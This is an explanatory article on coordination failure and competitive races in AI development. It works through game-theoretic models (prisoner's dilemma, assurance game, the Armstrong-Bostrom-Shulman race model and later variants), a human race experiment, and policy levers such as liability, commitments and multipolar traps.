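# Coordination failure as a source of AI risk, and whether AI development can be steered under present incentives

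## Coordination failure, competitive incentives and steering

A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties would exchange for another feasible one, but which persists because each acts separately. For example, herdsmen may overgraze a shared pasture, or states may arm against one another until all of them are less secure. Many accounts of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) describe this kind of failure. They concern the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, known as frontier developers, and the governments that regard those companies as a source of national power. Each developer may have sensible reasons to move quickly and to spend less on safety than it would like. If a poorly controlled system could do damage on the scale of a civilisation, acting on those reasons could lead to a result that none of the developers wanted. Among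 people who accept this, some think that competition leaves nobody able to change the course of AI development, some think that developers or governments can change it, and some think that they would be unwise to try.

### What counts as a coordination failure

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe a collective action problem among AI companies, in which every company would gain if all of them cooperated, but each thinks it does better by defecting. They use "cooperating" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and "defecting" to mean letting that investment fall. The companies can still compete over everything else.

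Askell and colleagues take an older definition from the social theorist Jon Elster, which requires that defection be in each actor's interest whatever the others do. Their own definition requires only that defection be in each company's interest given what it expects the others to do. Dasdan's preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), keeps the strict requirement as one of five conditions. The other four are several independent actors, choices that harm others, a joint gain from cooperation, and difficulty of enforcement. For AI, the looser definition seems more useful because it covers a developer that would hold back if it were sure its rivals would too.

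Coordination failure differs from ignorance of a risk. A developer that does not know its system is dangerous may underinvest in safety unintentionally, and better information might be enough to fix that. A coordination failure can persist even when developers know the risk. Dasdan summarises the psychologist Robyn Dawes as making this point about social dilemmas in general, which persist even when everyone involved understands the collective harm. A coordination failure also does not require malice. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that states can end up in an arms race although all of them prefer peace. Askell and colleagues do model companies as if they cared only for profit, but they do so to study a bad case and say they do not find the assumption plausible.

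A plain conflict of interest differs from a coordination failure because no alternative would be better for both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which the risk of disaster determines whether both players would do better by playing safe. In each round a player earns 1 if both play safe, 2 if both play unsafe, 2.4 for playing unsafe against a safe rival and 0.6 for playing safe against an unsafe one. Playing unsafe earns more whatever the other player does, but both players also earn more when both are unsafe than when both are safe, so there is no coordination failure within a single round. The danger accumulates over the race, though. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each over the whole game, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk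 of disaster passes about 13 percent, the safe pair does better and the players face a dilemma.

The word "failure" also describes the outcome only for the parties themselves. As Askell and colleagues point out, a price war is a collective action problem for the firms in it but mostly benefits their customers, which is why antitrust law protects such competition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites critics of proposals to slow AI development, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. A case for coordination among AI developers therefore has to show that outsiders gain from it too.

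### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. The name comes from a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each can shorten their own sentence by confessing, so both confess and serve longer than if both had kept silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual notation: T (temptation) is the payoff to a lone defector, R (reward) the payoff to each when both cooperate, P (punishment) the payoff to each when both defect, and S (sucker) the payoff to a lone cooperator. A prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S.

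In an assurance game, or stag hunt, R exceeds both T and P, while S is still the worst payoff. Each side then prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter will stay if he expects his partner to stay, but will go after the hare if he doubts it.

A small example gives both games. Two developers compete for a prize worth 10. If both are careful, they share it. If only one rushes, it takes the whole prize unless a catastrophe happens. The catastrophe has probability p, and if it happens, the prize is destroyed and both developers lose 20. If both rush, they split the prize and face the same probability of catastrophe.

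| One developer's position | Expected payoff | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rushes, the rival is careful (T) | 10 − 30p | 7 | 4 |
| Both are careful (R) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both rush (P) | 5 − 25p | 2.5 | 0 |
| It is careful, the rival rushes (S) | −20p | −2 | −4 |

At p = 0.1, rushing gives a developer a higher expected payoff whether its rival is careful (7 against 5) or rushing (2.5 against −2). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both developers rush and expect 2.5 each, half of what they would get if both were careful. At p = 0.2, a developer does better to be careful if its rival is careful (5 against 4) and to rush if its rival rushes (0 against −4). This is an assurance game. Joint care and joint rushing are both equilibria, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing only its own choice. The game changes from one type to the other at p = 1/6, where the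 payoff from rushing against a careful rival, 10 − 30p, equals the 5 from joint care.

Above p = 0.2, joint rushing has a negative value, so both developers would have done better never to compete. Yet it remains an equilibrium. At p = 0.3, for instance, joint rushing is worth −2.5 to each developer, but being careful alone is worth −6. The rival's rushing already exposes both to the catastrophe, so a developer that turns careful gives up its half of the prize without making anyone safer. This result depends on the example's assumption that a second rushing developer adds no risk. If each rushing developer brought its own independent chance p of catastrophe, joint rushing would stop being an equilibrium above p = 0.2, because one developer's restraint would then remove part of the danger.

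In the assurance game, a developer should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above (1 − p)/(5p). That threshold is 80 percent at p = 0.2 and 20 percent at p = 0.5. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, should rush whenever p is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. When p is between 17 and 29 percent, both developers therefore want joint care, but an uninformed one would still rush.

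### Beliefs about the risk decide which game is played

The two games in the example differ only in the value of p, and the developers act on the value they believe in. Two companies with the same technology and rewards could be in a prisoner's dilemma if they think the risk is 10 percent and in an assurance game if they think it is 20 percent. Suppose instead that one believes 10 percent and the other 20 percent, and each knows what the other thinks. The less worried developer rushes whatever the other does. The more worried one can foresee this, and its best reply is to rush too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this case as a variant of the prisoner's dilemma in which only one player needs a dominant reason to defect.

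*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about states by varying the severity of a catastrophe instead of its probability. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race toward superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If neither state is far ahead and both consider the harm from losing control small relative to the prize, a race is the only stable outcome. If they consider the harm larger, both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will exploit it. If they consider it very large, each pauses whatever the other does. In the worked example too, at p = 0.1, raising each developer's loss from a catastrophe from 20 to anything above 40 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

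Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China would both prefer joint restraint to a race for superintelligence if they understood the risks, and that the problem would then be one of trust. Critics of a moratorium tend to assume instead that racing is each state's best choice whatever the other does, because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, on this premise, a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. A race could also provoke a preemptive attack, or concentrate power so far that democracy at home did not survive.

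The argument seems sound, but it holds only if governments believe in the danger as firmly as in the advantage. Roussel and colleagues offer evidence that the perceived danger is rising, such as a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls and open letters are only indirect evidence of how much a government would risk on the question. Two of the paper's authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the moratorium proposal that the paper defends.

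### Catastrophe as an external cost

An external cost is the part of an action's cost that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Pollution is the usual example. In the worked example, a developer that rushes at p = 0.1 against a careful rival gains 2 and lowers its rival's payoff by 7. The example also leaves out the rest of the world, which might lose 200 in a catastrophe. A developer that had to bear that loss along with its own 20 would stop wanting to rush against a careful rival once p passed about 2 percent, while one that counts only its own loss would want to rush until p reached about 17 percent. Between those two figures, a developer that counts only its own loss may fully understand the danger and sincerely fear it, yet still take a risk that is far too large for society.

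A catastrophe on this scale would also hit the developers, but self-interest gives them reason to count only their own share of the harm. Askell and colleagues note that companies can give such harms too little weight even when the harms reach the company itself, and that a firm cannot lose more than it is able to pay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their future profits in a disaster, and they remark that firms would find it easier to slow down together if they also counted social losses.

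States face a version of the same problem. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If the US government regards Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, it builds the system, accepting a 10 percent risk to all of humanity to avoid a larger risk to itself.

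Other industries also reward speed, but drug companies do not usually race to the bottom, each lowering its safety standards because others have or might. According to Askell and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make these companies pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and even developers find its failures hard to predict. Some harms spread too widely for a court to assign to one company, and the largest would exceed what any company or insurer could cover.

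The example is itself biased against speed, because rushing only changes which developer wins the prize. If the public gained a great deal from having a system sooner, for instance through earlier medical treatments, society should accept some risk for speed. Much of the disagreement over whether slowing down would be wise is about how large that gain would be.

### The incentives that developers face

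Competitive incentives are the rewards and penalties that developers and states face as they compete for revenue, investment, talent, prestige and national power. Revenue is the most direct. The first company to offer a new capability can win customers who later find it troublesome to switch, and can secure scarce hardware and data before its rivals do. A developer that sells shares to the public, or plans to, also has to persuade investors that it will grow, and they may see a long delay for testing as lost ground. A lead also helps a company hire skilled researchers, who are scarce. Employees can counter these pressures, however, because some care a good deal about the effects of what they build.

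Developing AI faster than competitors is not necessarily an advantage. Askell and colleagues cite work on other industries suggesting that late entrants often do better than pioneers because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. Their own analysis addresses what they describe as more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

Rivalry between the United States and China influences governments, and through them companies. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Roussel and colleagues report that the institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had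 announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with over 53 billion dollars in investment.

### What steering can mean

Steering AI development means deliberately changing its direction or pace from what competition alone would produce. People also use the word more specifically for setting the pace of the whole field, choosing what to build, or making a single system behave as intended. Evidence that one of these is possible is only weak evidence that the others are.

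Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for it in September 2026. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, pace is a speed between zero (a pause) and one (a flat-out race), and safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate between the two. The more capable firm's system determines the risk, so a firm that slows down alone may only let its rival take the lead.

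Steering the direction of AI development means choosing what to build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Other AI development could continue. Katzke and Futerman similarly hold that the United States could keep a general technological lead over China without racing to superintelligence. They expect a treaty on AI as a whole to fail because inspectors would struggle to tell military from civilian uses, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out because of its enormous data centres. They concede that cheaper training methods, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to detect. A company acting alone can also steer this way on a small scale, for example by refusing to build a facial recognition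 system that threatens civil liberties.

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and no harmful aims of its own. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a system is aligned when it is trying to behave as its developer intends. The paper separates alignment from safety, since an aligned system can still fail for lack of ability, and a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make a system more dangerous. A developer could also align its own model very well without changing the pace of the field.

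Competition affects alignment through the alignment tax, which is the speed, money or capability a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Testing, data curation and extra research take money and time, and a constraint on what a system may do can make it less capable. The tax can also be zero, or negative if alignment makes the product more useful, and its size for a given system is an empirical question. In the worked example, the temptation to rush comes entirely from the speed that a careful developer gives up. If a careful developer were as fast as a reckless one, being the only one to rush would win a developer only half the prize and still bring the risk, so nobody would gain by it.

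In any of these senses, steering can mean influence at the margin or full control, and a disproof of full control is easily mistaken for a disproof of influence. In the example at p = 0.1, suppose developers face a penalty for rushing, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of customers. With a penalty of 1, both developers still rush. A penalty above 2 makes joint care an equilibrium, although each developer still needs to trust the other. Above 4.5, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. The penalty changes these incentives without anyone commanding the developers or deciding what they build. Askell and colleagues list other ways to shift such a game, including raising each company's confidence that its rivals will reciprocate and reducing what a company loses by being careful alone. They also caution that real companies choose how much to invest in safety, not simply whether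 to invest, so pressure too weak to end a race might still lead to some additional testing.

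## How a race between developers erodes safety

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential account of how competition could lead AI developers to cut corners. He wrote that a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the feared rival does not exist. He thought the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany might be close to having one. He expected the harm to safety to depend on how close the competitors are, how many there are, how far their aims conflict, and how much winning depends on capability rather than luck.

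Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run any chance of ending mankind. He later accepted a chance of up to about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the chance so precisely. Fear of Germany may only partly explain why the project accepted the risk. The draft paper *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2022) cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

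### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race as a game in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level because the other teams never finish their AIs.

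A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Cutting corners rarely changes the winner when µ is large, because teams usually differ so much in capability. When µ is small, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable but careful one. If µ is close to zero, no team takes any precautions in the only equilibrium.

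Armstrong and colleagues solve the game for three states of information. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. They thought the first case was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

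### How a follower limits the leader's safety

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than D below it. By undercutting just enough, the follower wins with a safety level of almost s − D, so its expected payoff is almost s − D. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the follower expects (1 − e)s. Undercutting pays when

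s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore hold its safety no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity (D/e), or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the limit is 0.25, and the probability of disaster at that limit is 0.75. If enmity falls to 0.4, both are 0.5. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety.

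The follower never wins in this equilibrium, but the threat that it might makes the leader lower its safety, which leaves both teams worse off. At e = 0.8, the leader's expected payoff is 0.25 and the follower's is 0.05. If the follower could make a binding promise not to undercut the leader, the leader would take full precautions and the payoffs would be four times as high, at 1 and 0.2. Without that promise, a follower facing a leader that takes full precautions could win by setting its own safety just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.8.

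The leader's safety level can be stable anywhere between D and D/e, so D/e is the most safety the leader can maintain. A follower that is going to lose anyway gives up nothing by dropping its precautions, and the leader then has to lower its own safety level further to stay ahead. With D = 0.2, the stable range is 0.2 to 0.25 when e = 0.8, and 0.2 to 0.5 when e = 0.4. Lower enmity therefore makes a safer race possible but does not guarantee one.

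### What teams know about one another

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
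| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. All n teams then choose the same safety level, µ/(en), capped at 1. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, but it adds danger only if that team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. With more teams, each has less reason to worry about the danger of its own system, so safety falls.

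When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take risks. Adding teams usually makes this race more dangerous too, but it lowers the risk when capability matters much more than cutting corners. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces it slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner between two.

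When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on enmity and µ, as the table shows. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams sometimes share more information and sometimes guard it, though they acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. They also suggest merging teams, reducing enmity through joint projects or common aims, and favouring technical approaches in which taking risks gains little.

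Emery-Xu, Park and Trager study the same question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In the draft that preceded the published paper, they object that the older model lets the slightest advantage decide the race with certainty, whereas real projects also depend on luck and on choices whose results nobody can foresee. They therefore make the chance of winning rise gradually with a competitor's lead, and vary how much a small lead matters. The older model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees a win.

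In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, revealing capabilities makes rivals race harder if they discover they are close and relax if they discover they are far apart. The first effect is stronger only when small leads are highly decisive. When luck plays a larger part in the race, public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how much a small technical lead in AI is worth, which nobody has established.

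Their other results agree better with the earlier ones. Races are more dangerous when enmity is higher, when the rivals' capabilities vary less, and generally when small leads are more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losers' systems cause disasters in their model. This makes races more dangerous, partly because the losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners on safety, and partly because each team then relies on the others' precautions.

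A wide lead may not always be safe, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Presumably a bitter rival that is far behind has little to lose by taking risks. If so, helping one country to a large lead would be a poor safety policy in bitter rivalries, where governments find it most attractive.

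### Several winners, and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues assume that one team finishes and the others stop, but in Polborn's model every player ends up with a version of the technology and uses it to compete, either for a single prize or for a share of one. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its version, and a looser version is stronger. If the loosest version in use passes some unknown threshold, a catastrophe happens that harms everyone equally.

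The least restricted AI system determines the risk of catastrophe, so a developer that is more careful than its rivals becomes less competitive without reducing the danger. It therefore loosens its restrictions until they match its rivals'. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction, even if they value winning differently. Which levels are stable depends only on the developer that most wants to win relative to how much it fears catastrophe. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium. Safer equilibria can also exist, but they disappear if a small advantage raises the chance of winning enough, even when every developer values winning far less than avoiding catastrophe.

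Competition still erodes safety when there are several winners. How much depends on how unequally they share the benefits. If a player's share hardly depends on its strength, it has little reason to cut corners. Developers could also agree in advance to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the older race model to firms that can commit to sharing very large profits, and finds that they join such a scheme more often when the competition is more dangerous. Sharing lowers what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, because a team loses less when a rival succeeds.

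Polborn's model also differs on how the number of rivals affects safety. A single developer would be the most careful, two rivals are the most reckless, and additional rivals make everyone more careful because a small loosening of safety is then less likely to change who wins. By his formula, this holds as long as the most reckless developer values winning less than avoiding the catastrophe. If that developer values winning more, three rivals are more reckless than two.

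A year later, Polborn and two colleagues at the University of Chicago reached the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Dziuda's seminar abstract, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (University of Illinois, 2026), adds that luck affects when each firm finishes, and that the chance of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at the firm that finishes first. The winner receives a prize if there is no catastrophe, and every firm suffers a large loss if there is one. When more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, and the risk rises.

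The two models probably disagree because they assume that different systems pose the danger. In Polborn's earlier model, the least restricted system endangers everyone, whoever wins, so a player that loosens its restrictions always bears the added risk. In the 2026 model, only the first system to arrive matters. A firm with many rivals will seldom be first, so its spending on safety usually protects nobody, and it has more reason to spend on speed. The same reasoning explains why adding teams raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' first case. Whether mergers among AI developers would reduce the risk therefore depends partly on whether the main danger is the first very powerful system or the least restricted one.

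Competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. An advantage to being first can lead firms to release too early, and this effect is stronger when their technologies are more alike. But firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience, and then too few of them enter the market. "Too early" and "too few" here are relative to what would maximise the firms' joint profit, which may differ from what is best for the public.

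### Racing when winning has negative value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only up to a critical market size, and that above this size they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

The earlier example of two developers had the same feature once the risk was high enough. At a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, a developer that rushes alone and takes the whole prize gets a payoff worth −2, but one that is careful while its rival rushes gets −8. Dziuda said in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe affects the firms whether or not they are in the market, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

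This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about catastrophe while investing heavily in the technology they fear. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds all of them relieves the pressure to match their rivals. The model shows that this behaviour can be consistent, but not whether a particular executive is sincere. An executive who was not worried might issue the same warnings to attract investors or keep out smaller competitors.

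A less obvious policy result is that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner but can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, the risk can fall because they may use some of the extra resources for safety. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated market.

Credible commitments also help. If one firm can convince its rivals that it will move slowly and invest in safety, they slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. The Harris School researchers think a publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

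Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this point about commitment, although they do not make it explicit. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, as before, if the leader could bind itself to complete safety, the follower would win with a safety level just under 0.8, and the probability of disaster would fall from 75 to about 20 percent. But the leader's expected utility would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, so it would be worse off for making the world safer. In a closer and less hostile race, with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, binding itself would raise the leader's expected utility from 0.2 to 0.45.

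But the commitment has to be irrevocable. Once the follower has chosen its safety level, the leader could win the race back by cutting its own safety very slightly. The follower would expect this and cut first, and the two would keep cutting until they returned to the original equilibrium. A published safety policy that a company is free to rewrite is a much weaker commitment than the one in this calculation.

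### An experiment with people

These models assume that players calculate well and care only about their payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

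The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, a risk that losers did not face. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds they had played unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but about 56 percent of choices were unsafe in both groups, which differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

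Members of the 10 percent group played unsafe 64 percent of the time, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation from each of the other groups. The researchers added this group later and drew it from a different mix of people, which makes the comparison less reliable. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, against 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In analyses that account for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk had no significant effect.

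The positive findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. When the players were roughly level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had played safe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. But the pattern may partly reflect some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In the preregistered analysis, which lets each pair have its own general tendency, the ratio falls to about 1.3 and is just short of statistical significance.

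The effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. Among players who had just played unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to do so again. The experiment gives moderate support to the idea that unsafe play provokes more unsafe play, and little to the idea that falling behind causes it.

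Fernández Domingos and Han point out that the game was short and simple, and that their analyses show associations rather than causes. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would behave without competition. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models above concern disasters that harm everyone. The stakes were a few pounds, and the participants were individuals rather than companies with boards, lawyers and safety staff. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported Han's work.

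### If safety costs less speed

In all these models, safety requires giving something up, and in most of them it is speed or competitive strength. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team with full safety loses 1 point of its score. Suppose instead that it loses k points. A follower then has to go D/k below the leader's safety level to overtake it, and the leader can keep its safety as high as D/(ke). With a lead D of 0.2 and enmity e of 0.8, reducing k from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of disaster from 75 to 50 percent, and reducing it to 0.25 removes the risk.

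The size of the alignment tax therefore matters as much as the size of the lead or the degree of enmity. An average figure could mislead, though, because some precautions pay for themselves and others only slow the developer down. Competition gives developers good reason to adopt the first kind and drop the second, so a company could improve its safety every year and still neglect the measures that matter most in a dangerous system, such as months of extra testing before release.

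### If the race has many rounds

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. Real developers release new systems every few months and can respond to their rivals' previous choices, which makes restraint easier to sustain. In the earlier example of two developers competing for a prize worth 10, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a developer gains 2 by rushing against a careful rival. If the rival then rushes in every later round, the developer gets 2.5 less per round than if both had stayed careful. Continued restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 44 percent, assuming that the developers lose 20 in a catastrophe but the series continues.

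The experiment had this structure, and its participants still played unsafe more than half the time. Imitation rewards restraint once both sides are careful, but it also keeps a pair reckless after a bad start. People who played unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to do so later.

Rivals can also exchange favours over time. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a pact in which the weaker side gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement because either side would lose by breaking it. But when the rewards of supremacy are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow.

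Repeated interaction does less to restrain developers as a race nears its end. A developer that believes its next system will give it a permanent advantage no longer has to fear retaliation, so it faces the one-time choice that Armstrong and colleagues describe. Uncertainty about which system will be decisive makes restraint easier, because a developer that cuts corners too early still has to face its rivals' response. A race to the bottom is therefore most likely when developers agree that the finish is close, which is also when their systems would be most dangerous.

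### If developers pay for the harm they cause

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for a team whether or not it caused the disaster. Liability would change this by making the team whose AI causes a disaster pay a penalty, L, on top of its other losses. The follower would then have less reason to undercut the leader's safety, because winning would expose it to a legal risk that it avoids by losing. The leader could keep its safety as high as (D + L + LD)/(e + L). With a lead (D) of 0.2 and enmity (e) of 0.8, a penalty worth half the prize reduces the probability of disaster from 75 to 38 percent, and a penalty worth three times the prize eliminates it.

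A penalty that large would be hard to collect, and there might be no court to enforce it after a disaster on the scale these models describe. Liability for smaller accidents is more practical and might still encourage precautions that also prevent large ones. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this effect. Its setbacks fell entirely on the people who took the risk, as they would under perfect liability, but raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 percent did not make them play more safely.

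Regulators could instead fine developers for missing precautions, without waiting for something to go wrong. A developer that skipped precautions would then be certain to pay, and a company too poor to cover the damage from a disaster could still afford the fine. But the regulator would have to measure how safe a system is before its release, and a fine based on a poor measure would reward developers for passing the test rather than for reducing the danger.

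## How competition can produce outcomes nobody chose

In the race models, harm comes from a dangerous system built too hastily. Most of that danger would disappear if every AI system did what its owner wanted, but several writers argue that competition could still lead to disaster. Companies and governments with obedient AI systems might have to keep sacrificing other things they value to avoid losing ground to rivals. After enough of these sacrifices, people could lose control of their economies and governments without anyone choosing it.

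### Multipolar traps

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a general pattern that he calls a multipolar trap. Several parties compete for something, and one of them finds that it can do better by sacrificing some other value. Those who refuse to do the same fall behind or die out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but the value is gone. Alexander's metaphor for these incentives is Moloch, the god to whom worshippers sacrificed children in return for victory. He took the metaphor from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and he stresses that no actual agent is in charge.

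One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean, but each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's pollution costs $300 a month.

| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 700 | $0 | $300 |
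| 1,000 | – | $0 |

A farm that switches off its filter saves $300 and loses $1 to its own pollution, so it gains $299 whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 1,000 players. Defecting farms earn at least as much as they did under full cooperation until more than 300 have defected, so they might not notice a problem for some time. Partial cooperation can still be worthwhile. If 400 farms kept their filters and 600 did not, the 400 would earn $100 each, rather than the zero they would earn if every farm defected, although each would still be tempted to switch off its filter.

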